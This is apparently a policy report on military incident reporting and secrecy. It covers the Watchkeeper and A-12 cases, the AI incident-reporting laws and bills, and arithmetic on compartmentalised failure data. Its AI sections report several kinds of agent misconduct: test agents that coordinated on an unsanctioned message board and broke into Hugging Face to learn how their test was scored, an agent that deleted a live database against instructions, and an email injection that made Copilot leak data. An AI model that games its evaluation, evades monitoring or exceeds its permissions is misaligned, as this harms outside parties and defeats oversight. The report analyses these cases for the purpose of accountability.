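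Laird (2025), in *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, argues that GAO makes the Osprey look worse than it is. He puts its long-run accident record near the middle for American military aircraft, and blames rising accident rates across several fleets on scarce resources, weaker training and strain on maintenance. But GAO found that the Air Force version had the highest serious accident rate of 37 Air Force aircraft types in five of the nine years it compared.

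Laird's point about training and maintenance is stronger. Of 242 reported causes of serious Osprey accidents, GAO classed 138 as human error in operations and 73 as equipment failures. Yet the joint office's risk assessment process left out training and staffing because the individual services controlled them. Better sharing of gearbox data would not have helped with those problems. The Pentagon accepted all five of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still listed them all as open in July 2026.

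### Britain's Watchkeeper drones

Britain publishes more of its military safety investigators' conclusions. The Defence Accident Investigation Branch conducts no-blame investigations, and a panel called a Service Inquiry examines the most serious accidents. The Ministry of Defence has published redacted versions of these inquiries, including their findings and recommendations. Four of the Army's Watchkeeper surveillance drones crashed in less than three years, which gives some idea of how much publication helps.

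Watchkeeper drone WK031 crashed at West Wales Airport on 16 October 2014. A second, WK006, crashed on 2 November 2015 while trying to land at Boscombe Down in Wiltshire. Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper all-weather capability ‘not true’* attributes both crashes to software flaws and flying in bad weather. The Army and the manufacturer, Thales, had described the drone as able to fly in all weather. After the second inquiry, the head of the Defence Safety Authority said they should stop considering it an all-weather aircraft.

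Publication came too late to prevent the second crash. The Ministry of Defence's *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) appeared on 12 August 2016, 22 months after the first crash and nine months after the second. The panel for the Defence Safety Authority's *Watchkeeper 006* (2016) had finished its work eight days earlier. The Army and Thales may have learned about the first drone's faults well before the public did, but if so, they did not do enough to prevent another crash in bad weather.

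Two more Watchkeepers fell into Cardigan Bay, on 3 February and 24 March 2017. The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017) reports that the remaining 52 drones stayed on the ground for four months. When the article appeared in November, the ministry had not disclosed the causes.

The inquiry into the last of the four could build on the earlier inquiries. Under its terms of reference, printed in the Defence Safety Authority (2019) report, the panel had to look for significant similarities with the causes of the 2014 and 2015 crashes. It was not to spend time reinvestigating problems the military already knew about. A panel can do this only if previous investigators recorded their findings and it can read them, though the findings need not be public.

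Janes reports that the two 2017 inquiries found shortcomings in the flight-control system and in the drone's ability to operate in cold weather. A similar combination of software and weather was behind the earlier crashes, but this doesn't show that the same fault came back. A drone can have several unrelated software errors, and ice can cause different trouble from wind or rain. The safest conclusion is that publishing the first two reports did not stop Watchkeepers from crashing, and that repairs after the earlier crashes did not make the drone reliable in difficult weather.

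Poor understanding of the drone may have been a greater obstacle to learning than secrecy. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both Thales and the ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works". He also thought they had used too little simulation and data, and had made the drone too complicated for its operators. An organisation that does not fully understand a system can repair the fault that caused one crash without noticing the fault that could cause the next, even if it publishes its findings freely.

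The ministry may have stayed silent in 2017 to protect an unfinished inquiry or to avoid embarrassment, and there is little evidence to show which. It later released reports that were damaging to the programme, which is evidence against a sustained attempt to avoid blame. The redactions may have been meant to protect secrets, but they may also protect the people involved.

The delay in publishing is harder to defend. The panel's covering note in the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) is dated 20 April 2018, but the Ministry of Defence did not publish the report until 11 April 2019, when it also released its *Service Inquiry report into the Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle* (2019). Other drone makers and foreign armed forces that relied on the public versions learned why the aircraft had crashed more than two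 years after the fact, long after the grounding of the rest of the fleet had ended.

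## AI incident reporting: civilian rules, the defence exemption and the US military's plans

The Ministry of Defence decided for itself when to tell the public why its Watchkeeper drones had crashed. Civilian AI developers are losing some of that freedom, because several laws require them to report certain incidents to a public authority within a fixed number of days, though not usually to the public. These laws largely exempt military use. The US armed forces have no comparable reporting system, and in 2026 Congress began considering whether to create one.

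### What civilian developers must report

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has one of the broadest reporting rules. Article 73 applies to companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid. They must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads to one of these outcomes, even indirectly:

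- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious harm to property or the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules for high-risk AI systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so delaying those rules would also delay most of its practical effect.

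The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of frontier models, the general-purpose models that take the most computing power to train. New York's RAISE Act sets similar duties from January 2027. Since 2021, the federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has required reports of crashes involving automated driving.

| Rule | Who reports | Who receives the report | Deadline |
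|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days, but 10 after a death and 2 for disrupted infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, but 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | The state government | 72 hours |
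| Federal crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | NHTSA | 5 days for serious crashes, monthly for some minor ones |

These rules mostly exclude near misses, which aviation regulators treat as some of their best evidence. California's law comes closest to including them, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is harmed, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But it would probably not cover a frontier model that gives a hospital dangerous advice if a nurse catches the error in time.

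The public sees only part of what these authorities collect. California exempts the reports from its public records law, and from 2027 its emergency office is to publish a yearly summary without names. NHTSA posts its crash data online, but companies can ask it to withhold the written account of a crash as confidential business information. Tesla has routinely asked for this, so readers can learn that one of its cars crashed but not how.

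The EU Act also requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to inform the provider (the developer) immediately, before it informs anyone else. Anthropic had no guarantee of such notice about incidents involving Claude Gov.

Two bills from June 2026 would extend reporting across the United States. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require certain model developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the House Science Committee, the other bill, *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws under NIST, the federal standards agency.

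### The defence exemption

Article 2 of the EU Act excludes AI systems that organisations sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the organisation is an army or a private contractor. The word "exclusively" makes the rule harder to apply to dual-use products, and the Act's introductory text explains how to treat them. The table applies that explanation to an invented company that makes face-recognition software.

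| What happens to the software | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The company sells it only to armies | No |
| The company sells it to both police forces and armies | Yes to the product, but not to the armies' use of it |
| An army buys the police version and adapts it | Not to the army's use |
| A police force starts using the army version | Yes |

Suppose the software confuses two people and the police arrest the wrong one. Once Article 73 takes effect, the company will have to report the incident if the arrest breaches the person's fundamental rights. If the software makes the same mistake for soldiers at a checkpoint, the Act does not require anyone to report it. Civilian users therefore have no right to learn from a product's failures in military use, even though an army that uses the product can learn from its civilian failures.

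The exemption has reasonable grounds. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member countries, and consumer product inspectors are not an obvious choice to receive reports on missile failures. Countries can still write their own military reporting rules, and how much the exemption limits learning depends on whether they do.

The exemption is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The Act separately requires companies that provide the most capable of these models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A model that a company also sells to the public does not become exclusively military because an army uses it. A separate version for armed forces, like Claude Gov, seems much closer to qualifying for the exemption. The distinction may matter little in practice, because companies cannot report incidents they do not know about.

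California's law has two exceptions that matter for defence. It does not count lawful federal government activity as a catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the Pentagon's contract forbids a company to discuss classified use, the company can probably withhold an incident in that use from the state. The company must still report a fault it finds in its public model, even if the Pentagon also uses that model.

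### What a public registry can show

Researchers can compile incidents that no law requires anyone to report. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records of events involving AI agents, which are programs that act through tools such as email or a database, in *The Agent Incident Registry*. They searched 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, news reports and court records, and merged duplicate accounts. Each record must have a public source and a word-for-word quotation that supports it. They set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source.

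The registry separates harm that occurred from harm that researchers showed to be possible. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything, which the registry counts as real harm. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. This counts only as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

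| How the event came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks or attempts outside the laboratory | 110 | 92 |
| Failures with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Weaknesses that researchers disclosed or demonstrated | 285 | 5 |
| Total | 487 | 184 |

Real harm occurred in 38% of the records, but this is not the chance that an agent will cause harm. If researchers had published twice as many weaknesses, with the same small share involving real harm, the overall figure would have fallen to about 24% without any agent becoming safer. The figure also depends on which publishers the registry draws on. Among the 336 records in which a generative system acted, 24% involved real harm, but excluding the ten largest sources raises that share to 40%.

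The same problem affects the comparison between levels of autonomy. Real harm occurred in 54% of these records for fully autonomous systems and 8% of those for systems that need a person's approval. This difference does not show that human approval prevents most harm, because the records on approval-based systems include only two events that happened outside research, while those on fully autonomous systems include 33. Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to draw a conclusion about autonomy.

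The registry is more useful for finding what testers have overlooked. All 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent, a test set for AI agents, involve an attacker, but the registry has 92 failures in which nobody attacked. A military tester could turn some of these failures into test scenarios without revealing anything about a weapon. For example, the tester could order a logistics agent not to alter a supply database, then give it a task that would be easier to complete by doing so.

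Military failures can enter the registry only if someone makes them public. The armed forces could, however, keep a secret registry and use it to calculate failure rates, provided that users recognised and reported the failures. Kumar and colleagues cannot calculate failure rates because they do not know how often people use each agent. An air force knows how many hours its drones fly, and the Pentagon and its contractors can count the prompts on their networks.

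### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. An investigation published in August by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not approved. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored rather than at stealing the answers.

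METR could hardly have reached these conclusions without detailed records of what the agents wrote and did. Within weeks, other developers running many agents at once could use the findings to check for hidden channels between the agents. In November, California sued OpenAI over the break-in, and the lawsuit may allow a court to examine the company's safeguards.

Even if the agents had been running in a classified setting, Hugging Face could still have noticed the intrusion, because it is an outside company with its own computers. If they had broken into another military network instead, the victim would have been under the same secrecy rules as the attacker, and outsiders might never have heard about the intrusion.

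METR's staff would have needed security clearances and a government task that required the records. If the agents had run under an arrangement like Claude Gov's, OpenAI would have had no records to supply. The Pentagon could still have conducted its own investigation of the break-in. The main loss would have been the independent check and the chance for other developers to learn from it.

Some of METR's findings could probably have been published even under military secrecy. A careful official could disclose that agents used an unsanctioned message board, which reveals nothing about a military target, and withhold the method of the break-in, which might help an enemy. The state secrets privilege might have kept evidence out of California's lawsuit, depending on what the records contained.

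Civilian openness also has limits. California's law does not require developers to give outside investigators access. Air crash investigators have a right to the evidence, but nobody yet has an equivalent right after an AI incident. It is also unclear whether the law required a report on the break-in. Most of its reporting categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, though the one on deceiving the developer might cover the message board.

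### The Pentagon's unfinished repository

The Pentagon announced in November 2023 that it was building its own collection of AI failures. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon developing repository to document when AI goes wrong*, the AI Incident Repository was one of about 70 items in a new toolkit for responsible AI and would hold "AI incidents and failures for review and to improve future development". Staff could not use it yet, so the toolkit referred them to the public AI Incident Database, whose examples included self-driving cars hitting pedestrians.

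There is little sign that the repository became a working system for the whole department. In May 2026 a lawyer at Wiley Rein wrote that no federal programme comprehensively monitored AI incidents (Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*). That does not rule out a small internal collection. But the House committee then proposed creating a central programme, which would be odd if the Pentagon already had one that worked.

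The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) notes that the defence act for fiscal 2026 contains numerous provisions on cybersecurity and AI. The act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its directive on autonomous weapons, under which senior officials must review certain weapons before development and again before use. This helps legislators see which weapons skipped a review, but not what happened afterwards, and weapons that passed review can also fail.

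### The House plan

The proposal for fiscal 2027 goes much further. Section 1501 of the draft in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one programme for reporting, analysing and fixing AI incidents throughout the Pentagon. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

- It causes unintended harm to operations, safety or security.
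- It operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits.
- It materially degrades performance or reliability in real use or a realistic test.
- It behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant unintended harm.

The draft's definition is broader than the civilian ones because it includes near misses and poor performance. The Hugging Face break-in would easily have qualified if the agents had belonged to the Pentagon. The towboat accident off California would probably count too, even if the towboat had stayed upright and the incident had caused no harm. The draft also covers vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that someone could exploit or that could lead to unintended behaviour.

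The Secretary of Defense would appoint an official to receive the reports, look for recurring faults and send out alerts. The official would sort the reports by whether they need a response from the whole department, one programme or one local unit. For a department-wide problem, the official would have to require a written correction plan. Users could keep operating the system only after someone had confirmed that any fixes in the plan were in place. This is the draft's closest equivalent to aviation's airworthiness directives.

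Whether other programmes learn of a fault would depend largely on how the official sorts the reports. If a navigation fault appears in one drone, the official could treat it as a matter for that programme, even if three other drones use the same software. The draft would have the official issue alerts "as appropriate" but does not expressly require a warning to similar programmes. Even so, one office would see reports from all the programmes, a position no organisation was in before the crash of Flight 514.

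The draft also requires a way to give people timely access to logs, system data and information about the model. This could combine the two kinds of knowledge that the Claude Gov arrangement kept separate, but the draft does not specify whether developers would get access or only the Pentagon's own analysts.

#### Protection for people who report

Service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors could all make protected reports. If they did so in good faith, the Pentagon could not retaliate against them on the basis of "that report alone". Brown warns that this may protect contractors less than they hope. If a company reports a flaw in its targeting software and a test then confirms it, the company might still lose the contract because of the test result.

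The wording is understandable, since the Pentagon needs to be able to stop buying a product that does not work. But the draft still gives people who report incidents less protection than civil aviation does, because it doesn't guarantee anonymity or excuse honest mistakes. It directs the Pentagon to emphasise reporting without punishment and to borrow from established safety programmes, so the detailed rules could offer more protection.

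#### Secret incidents

The duty to report covers "any" AI incident, with no exception for classified ones. The Secretary would have to set up procedures to protect classified and commercially sensitive information in protected reports, but the section does not mention compartments or special access programmes. If an AI system failed inside one, the manager of that compartment or programme could argue that the official was not approved to hear about it. The official could point to the word "any", but would still need someone to grant access.

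This may become more common. The same draft orders a plan to modernise top secret and special access networks, including their AI computing equipment. The manager also has a legitimate worry that an office collecting reports of every serious weakness in military AI would be an excellent target for spies.

The armed services and defence spending committees in Congress would get a yearly report from 2027 to 2031 on the number of incidents, the main trends and the corrections made. The report would have to be unclassified but could have a classified annex. That wording does not rule out marking the main report as controlled unclassified information. The Pentagon used a similar gap in 2021 to restrict its weapons testing report, until Congress tightened the law.

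Another part of the committee's bill is more explicit about publication. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of its report on the results of the investigation into a strike on Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The title of that section names an elementary school. The May draft's section on AI incidents has no such requirement. However, the general rule about posting reports to Congress, which POGO cited in the dispute over testing reports, might apply.

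### Senator Gillibrand's alternative

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat from New York, introduced a different plan on 2 June. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would require companies that supply frontier models to the Pentagon to report incidents. It mainly covers security incidents, such as stolen models, foreign infiltration and tampering with training data, but it also covers "materially concerning" behaviour that the company has not already disclosed, including deception, evasion of safeguards and unauthorised autonomous action.

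| | House draft | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The draft does not say who must, but staff and contractors may make protected reports | Suppliers of frontier models |
| Main subject | Harm, poor performance, near misses and vulnerabilities | Security breaches and dangerous model behaviour |
| Deadline | "Prompt" | 72 hours for most breaches, 7 days for vulnerabilities and concerning behaviour |
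| What Congress gets | A yearly report | Notice of each incident within 7 days |

The two bills would cover different failures. If a spy stole a model, Gillibrand's would require the company to report the theft within three days of discovering it. Her bill probably wouldn't cover the towboat accident, because software that steers a boat is unlikely to be a frontier model. If Claude Gov confused two towns, the supplier would have nothing to report until a user told it about the error. The House draft would cover both the towboat accident and the confusion of the towns, at least if the model's error affected a mission and somebody noticed.

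Gillibrand's bill is stronger on sending information to several offices at once. The Pentagon would have to pass each company's report to its chief AI office, the officials who oversee purchasing, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and others. Congress would also hear about incidents the Pentagon discovered itself (section 5 of the Senate bill). The Pentagon would not have to send reports to managers of other programmes using the same model, though the Secretary could add them as recipients.

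The bill would also require some of the records that investigators need. Before the Pentagon used AI to support lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm that the system's known limitations and failure modes had been documented. The Pentagon would also have to keep logs good enough for a later investigation and monitor the system continuously after deployment. These requirements would make it easier to investigate a mistaken strike, although they would not reveal who was in the building that was hit.

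### What has survived in Congress

The House committee kept the AI incident programme in the bill it approved. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists the programme among the bill's provisions, and it appears as section 1502 in the committee's published version. Its wording may have changed since the May draft. The full House started from the committee's text, considered floor amendments and passed the bill on 22 July, so the programme probably remained in the bill unless an amendment removed it.

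The disputes over the bill had little to do with AI. Most House Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and it passed by only 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). House Republicans also arranged to attach a contested measure on voter identification before sending the bill to the Senate. The week before, Democrats had blocked the Senate's own defence bill over the war.

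Neither bill had become law by 24 July, the date of the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). In early October the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, was still writing to the leaders of both armed services committees about the legislation (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). Since the 1970s, Congress and the president have on average completed the yearly defence act about 45 days after the fiscal year begins on 1 October.

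Gillibrand's bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee eight days before the committee approved its own defence bill in a closed session. The negotiators could in principle combine the two approaches, so that suppliers would report what they found in their own laboratories and military users would report what went wrong in the field.

### Speed and the incentive to report

Any reporting programme would have to work under the AI strategy that Hegseth issued in January 2026. In it, he treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. He calls for the Pentagon to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of public release. The strategy also creates a board that can waive internal requirements that stand in the way, unless a statute imposes them.

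Suppose an officer's AI program mislabels several vehicles during an exercise, but nobody is hurt. If she reports the error, her superiors may order more tests and her unit may miss its deadline, while most of the benefit goes to other units that use the program. There is a good chance that nobody will find out if she doesn't report it. A memorandum that describes delay as the greater danger gives her more reason to stay silent, even though it contains no instruction to hide anything.

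The House draft would protect the officer from retaliation over her report, but she could still get a reputation for slowing things down. One of the draft's strongest safety measures could also discourage her from reporting. If a report can force the whole department to stop using a system until someone confirms a fix, a commander who needs the system has a reason to describe the fault as minor. Pilots who report to NASA rarely risk causing a shutdown like this.

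Contractors face a similar choice. Brown suggests that companies may hesitate to show the Pentagon unfinished models if they have to report a wide range of flaws. This is plausible, though it comes from a law firm that advises contractors. Gillibrand's bill would partly address the problem by requiring every supplier of a frontier model to accept the same reporting clause, so that none could gain an advantage by refusing it.

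Speed can also help an organisation learn. If the Pentagon replaces a model within weeks, it can fix a fault sooner than it could in a weapon that stays the same for a decade. But the new model may have new faults, and testers can check for the old ones only if somebody recorded them. Frequent software changes therefore increase the need for a shared record of failures.

A statute would at least put the reporting duty outside the authority of Hegseth's board. The May draft contains both the incident programme and a separate framework for deploying AI models rapidly, so its drafters evidently thought the Pentagon could do both. It is too early to say whether the memorandum has made people less willing to report, and even the Pentagon would find it hard to tell without a central count of incidents from before January 2026.

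## What is lost when each programme sees only its own failures

A central count of incidents would help most with rare faults, because a single programme may not use a system often enough to see a pattern. Compartments, which limit secret information to people approved for one subject, can divide the evidence of a fault among so many groups that none has enough to act on. The following arithmetic illustrates the effect with invented numbers, since nobody outside the armed forces knows the real ones.

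### One fault in ten compartments

Suppose ten compartments use the same AI model to guide drones. Each flies 300 missions, for a total of 3,000, and the model has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 missions.

If a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on any one mission, the chance that all 3,000 missions avoid it is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who could see every mission would therefore have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

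One sighting of a fault may not be enough for people to recognise it. Before the crash of TWA Flight 514, another airline dismissed the same mistake as one crew's misreading, and a second report would have made that harder to believe. If a fault has a 0.001 chance of appearing on each of 3,000 missions, the chance of exactly one sighting is 3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999²⁹⁹⁹, or about 15%. The chance of none is about 5%, which leaves an 80% chance of at least two. The same formulas give the figures for one compartment.

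| Sightings of the fault | All 3,000 missions | One compartment's 300 missions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 74% |
| Exactly one | 15% | 22% |
| At least one | 95% | 26% |
| At least two | 80% | 4% |

Each of the ten compartments has about a 96.3% chance of not seeing the fault twice. The chance that none of them sees it twice is 0.963¹⁰, or 69%, which leaves a 31% chance that at least one does.

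Either way, the fault appears an average of three times in 3,000 missions. But if it appears exactly three times, there is a 72% chance that each appearance is in a different compartment. Three officers would then each have one odd event on file and no reason to suspect a recurring fault.

### What a clean record proves

A programme that has seen no failures can still estimate how high its failure rate could be. After n trials without a failure, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on that rate at about 3/n.

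The bound is the failure rate, p, at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, so np must be about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. Dividing by n gives the rule that p is about 3/n.

After 3,000 clean missions, a pooled programme could put the failure rate below about one in 1,000, while a compartment with 300 clean missions could only put it below one in 100. Ten such compartments would together have the evidence for the lower bound, but none of their managers could use it. A manager who needed that much assurance would have to fly another 2,700 missions.

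The rule also assumes that people notice and report every failure. If they report only a quarter, the bound on the true failure rate is four times higher, at about 12/n. For a single compartment, that is one failure in 25 missions.

### Learning the same lesson ten times

Suppose that each appearance of the fault has a 25% chance of producing a report, and that a report leads immediately to a fix. On average, the first report comes after 1/0.25, or four, appearances, counting the one reported. If the programme is pooled, that report is enough to fix all ten groups of drones. If the compartments are isolated, each needs its own report, so the fault appears an average of 40 times in all.

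The fault takes an average of 4,000 missions to appear four times. If the 3,000 missions are a year's work, the pooled programme gets its first report after an average of 16 months, while a compartment flying 300 missions a year waits more than 13 years. The Pentagon would almost certainly have replaced the model by then, so the isolated compartments might never reach 40. But they would still not know about the fault, so they would be no better prepared if the next model had it too.

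The chance of getting at least one report within a year is therefore a more practical comparison. A reported failure happens on one mission in 4,000, so that chance is 53% for the pooled programme and 7% for a single compartment.

### When the assumptions fail

These results assume that every compartment has the same fault, that missions are independent, and that all compartments report equally well. Each assumption can be wrong, with different effects on the results.

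Pooling helps less when the fault is more common in some compartments than in others. Suppose it comes from a camera that only one compartment uses, and appears there once in 100 missions. The average across all ten compartments is still one in 1,000, but the compartment with the camera has a 95% chance of seeing the fault in its own records, and an 80% chance of seeing it twice. It would gain almost nothing from the pool, and the overall average might make its drones look safer than they are.

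Missions are often not independent, because drones that fly together meet the same weather and enemy. Suppose they fly in batches of ten, and the fault strikes one batch in 1,000 but hits every drone in it. The 3,000 missions provide only 300 separate chances to find the fault. The chance of seeing it falls from 95% to 26% when records are pooled, and from 26% to 3% within a single compartment. But ten drones failing together are hard to dismiss as a fluke.

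Unequal reporting makes isolation worse. If five compartments report 45% of a failure's appearances and the other five report 5%, the overall rate is still 25%, and a pooled programme still has an average of four appearances before the first report. In isolation, the five compartments that report more would have about 11 appearances between them, and the five that report less would have 100. Pooling lets the compartments that report less benefit from the others' reports.

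People might report less if they knew their reports would leave the compartment, but in this example the reporting rate would have to fall from 25% to 2.5% before the pool had as many failures as ten isolated compartments.

### Why shared models make this more important

Separately built weapons often have different faults. If two companies write their own navigation software, they will probably make different mistakes, unless they bought a part or some code from the same supplier. Even two aircraft of the same type differ as their parts wear out.

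Every copy of an AI model starts with the same learned parameters. If training has left a model prone to mistaking snow-covered trucks for buildings, every programme that uses it to identify trucks has the problem. The Pentagon signed contracts with four leading AI companies in 2025, so many of its programmes may come to depend on the same few models.

The copies can still come to differ, because programmes may run different versions, connect them to different sensors or train them further on their own secret data, as the Pentagon has proposed. A fault from the original training could survive these changes, but each programme could also add its own. Anyone pooling the reports would need to know which version was running and what the programme had changed.

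A shared model also makes it more likely that several programmes will fail at once. An enemy who finds a way to fool the model in one drone can try the same trick on every other system that uses it. American compartments do not restrict what the enemy can compare, so if its troops meet the model in several weapons, they could end up with a better record of its failures than any one programme has.

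One reason to keep some design teams apart is that they may solve the same problem differently. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (Westwick, 2021) describes how the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, strictly isolated the Lockheed and Northrop teams developing stealth aircraft in the 1970s. Lockheed used flat panels, while Northrop used curves. But DARPA managers, who could see both companies' work, liked a flying wing that Lockheed had considered. They hinted at it to Northrop, which later used the layout for its B-2 bomber.

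Separation gave the Air Force two different designs to choose from, but it provides no such choice when ten compartments all use the same model.

### How much one cleared office recovers

A safety office with access to all ten compartments would recover everything lost in the example if it received the reports, recognised them as the same fault and could send the fix to everyone. The table shows the effect of closing some compartments to the office. The last column assumes that programmes in the closed compartments have to learn from their own failures.

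| Compartments the office can see | Chance it sees the fault at least once | Chance it sees it at least twice | Average appearances before all ten have the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 4% | 40 |
| 5 | 78% | 44% | 24 |
| 8 | 91% | 69% | 12 |
| 10 | 95% | 80% | 4 |

An office with access to eight compartments is nearly as likely to notice the fault as one with access to all ten. But keeping the other two closed triples the number of failures, from four to twelve. The most secret programmes are the most likely to stay closed, so they would probably have most of the extra failures.

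The office would also need the authority to warn other compartments. Without it, the office could read every report and know about the fault, but the other compartments would still suffer 40 failures. If the fault appears three times a year, every four months spent clearing a warning for release allows one more appearance on average. To work out a failure rate, the office would need to know how many missions each compartment had flown, which may be secret.

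### The A-12 and the lessons of earlier stealth aircraft

The builders of the A-12, a secret stealth attack plane for aircraft carriers, said they had not received the lessons of earlier secret weapons. The A-12 was not an autonomous system. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a fixed-price contract worth $4.8 billion to develop it. By December 1990 the companies were almost two years behind schedule, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). They had spent $3.88 billion when the Navy cancelled the contract on 7 January 1991, and the plane never flew.

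The Air Force already had Lockheed's F-117A and was testing Northrop's B-2, both of them special access programmes. The A-12's builders sued over the cancellation, arguing that the government had learned by trial and error which approaches to stealth worked and had not told them. *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. United States* (Hodges, 1996) lists the knowledge they said they lacked, including how to estimate weight and make composite parts. The companies eventually got access to both programmes, but said it came too late.

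They had some reason to expect it sooner. John Lehman, a former Secretary of the Navy, testified that at the start there was an "unquestioned assumption" that the Navy would have full access to B-2 technology. He described the A-12 as a smaller version of the B-2, and thought using the Air Force's data would save an enormous amount of money in wind tunnel tests and development.

The A-12's problems are also consistent with the missing knowledge. Hodges, the trial judge, wrote that the companies had particular trouble keeping its weight down. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) reports that the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight and that officials saw composites as the biggest problem.

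The government replied that the companies had learned about stealth from other secret programmes they worked on. Hodges thought this was possible but could not find out, because the evidence lay in programmes whose existence might itself be secret. Two witnesses had already let secrets slip in their depositions. He decided that a trial without the secret evidence would be a "sham". The Supreme Court later agreed that the courts could not decide the question, and left each side with the money it already had. The compartments had prevented the courts from finding out whether the builders had been denied the lessons.

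The companies' account calls for some caution because they raised the complaint in a claim for an extra $1.4 billion, when they were already in serious trouble. GAO's *A-12 Default Termination Issues* (1991) notes that in that claim they also blamed delays caused by the Navy, a flawed acquisition strategy and the commercial impossibility of the job.

How much the files would have helped is also unclear. Westwick notes that stealth depended heavily on the skill of factory workers, who had to handle radar-absorbing materials that changed with temperature and humidity. RAND's *Bomber R&D Since 1945* found that firms with experience of important new technologies have a distinct advantage. The Navy could have drawn on some of that experience without the files, since Northrop was on the team that lost the competition to build the A-12.

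### Other explanations for the failure

Several other problems could have made the A-12 fail even if its builders had known everything about the B-2. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the builders allowed nine months to get from design to assembly, when 14 was normal. A fixed price left little room for unexpected problems with new technology. The two partners were also reluctant to share technology because they were on rival teams for an Air Force fighter, a commercial motive that more clearances would not have removed.

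These causes are hard to separate. The magazine quotes the Navy's investigator, Chester Paul Beach, who thought the amount of engineering work on the airframe was the first sign of delay. Better knowledge of composites might have reduced that work, but nobody has shown by how much. In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation and General Dynamics Corporation v. United States of America*, Hodges (2007) upheld the cancellation because the companies were not going to meet the schedule, a finding that does not explain why they had fallen behind.

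There is better evidence that secrecy delayed the discovery of the cost overrun. *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (Abba, 2026) describes a Pentagon office that routinely checked the costs of large contracts but could not check the A-12 because the programme was too highly classified. The office, where Abba was a senior analyst, did not get access until 26 March 1990, as part of a review of four major aircraft.

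Gary Christle, the head of the office, compared the A-12's cost reports with those of earlier aircraft at the same stage. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) records that within a day or two he projected an overrun of at least $1 billion. His work was close to what a cleared safety office would do, since the A-12's figures were most informative when compared with those of other programmes.

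But people inside the compartment had already seen signs of trouble. By July 1989 a Navy cost analyst had noted that the contract might run $200 million over its ceiling. In October the Pentagon's comptroller drafted a warning of a $500 million overrun, but his office withdrew it after the Secretary of the Navy and the Pentagon's acquisition chief, John Betti, disagreed. In his inquiry, Beach concluded that the existing controls were good enough to reveal the problems, but that officials had not operated them properly.

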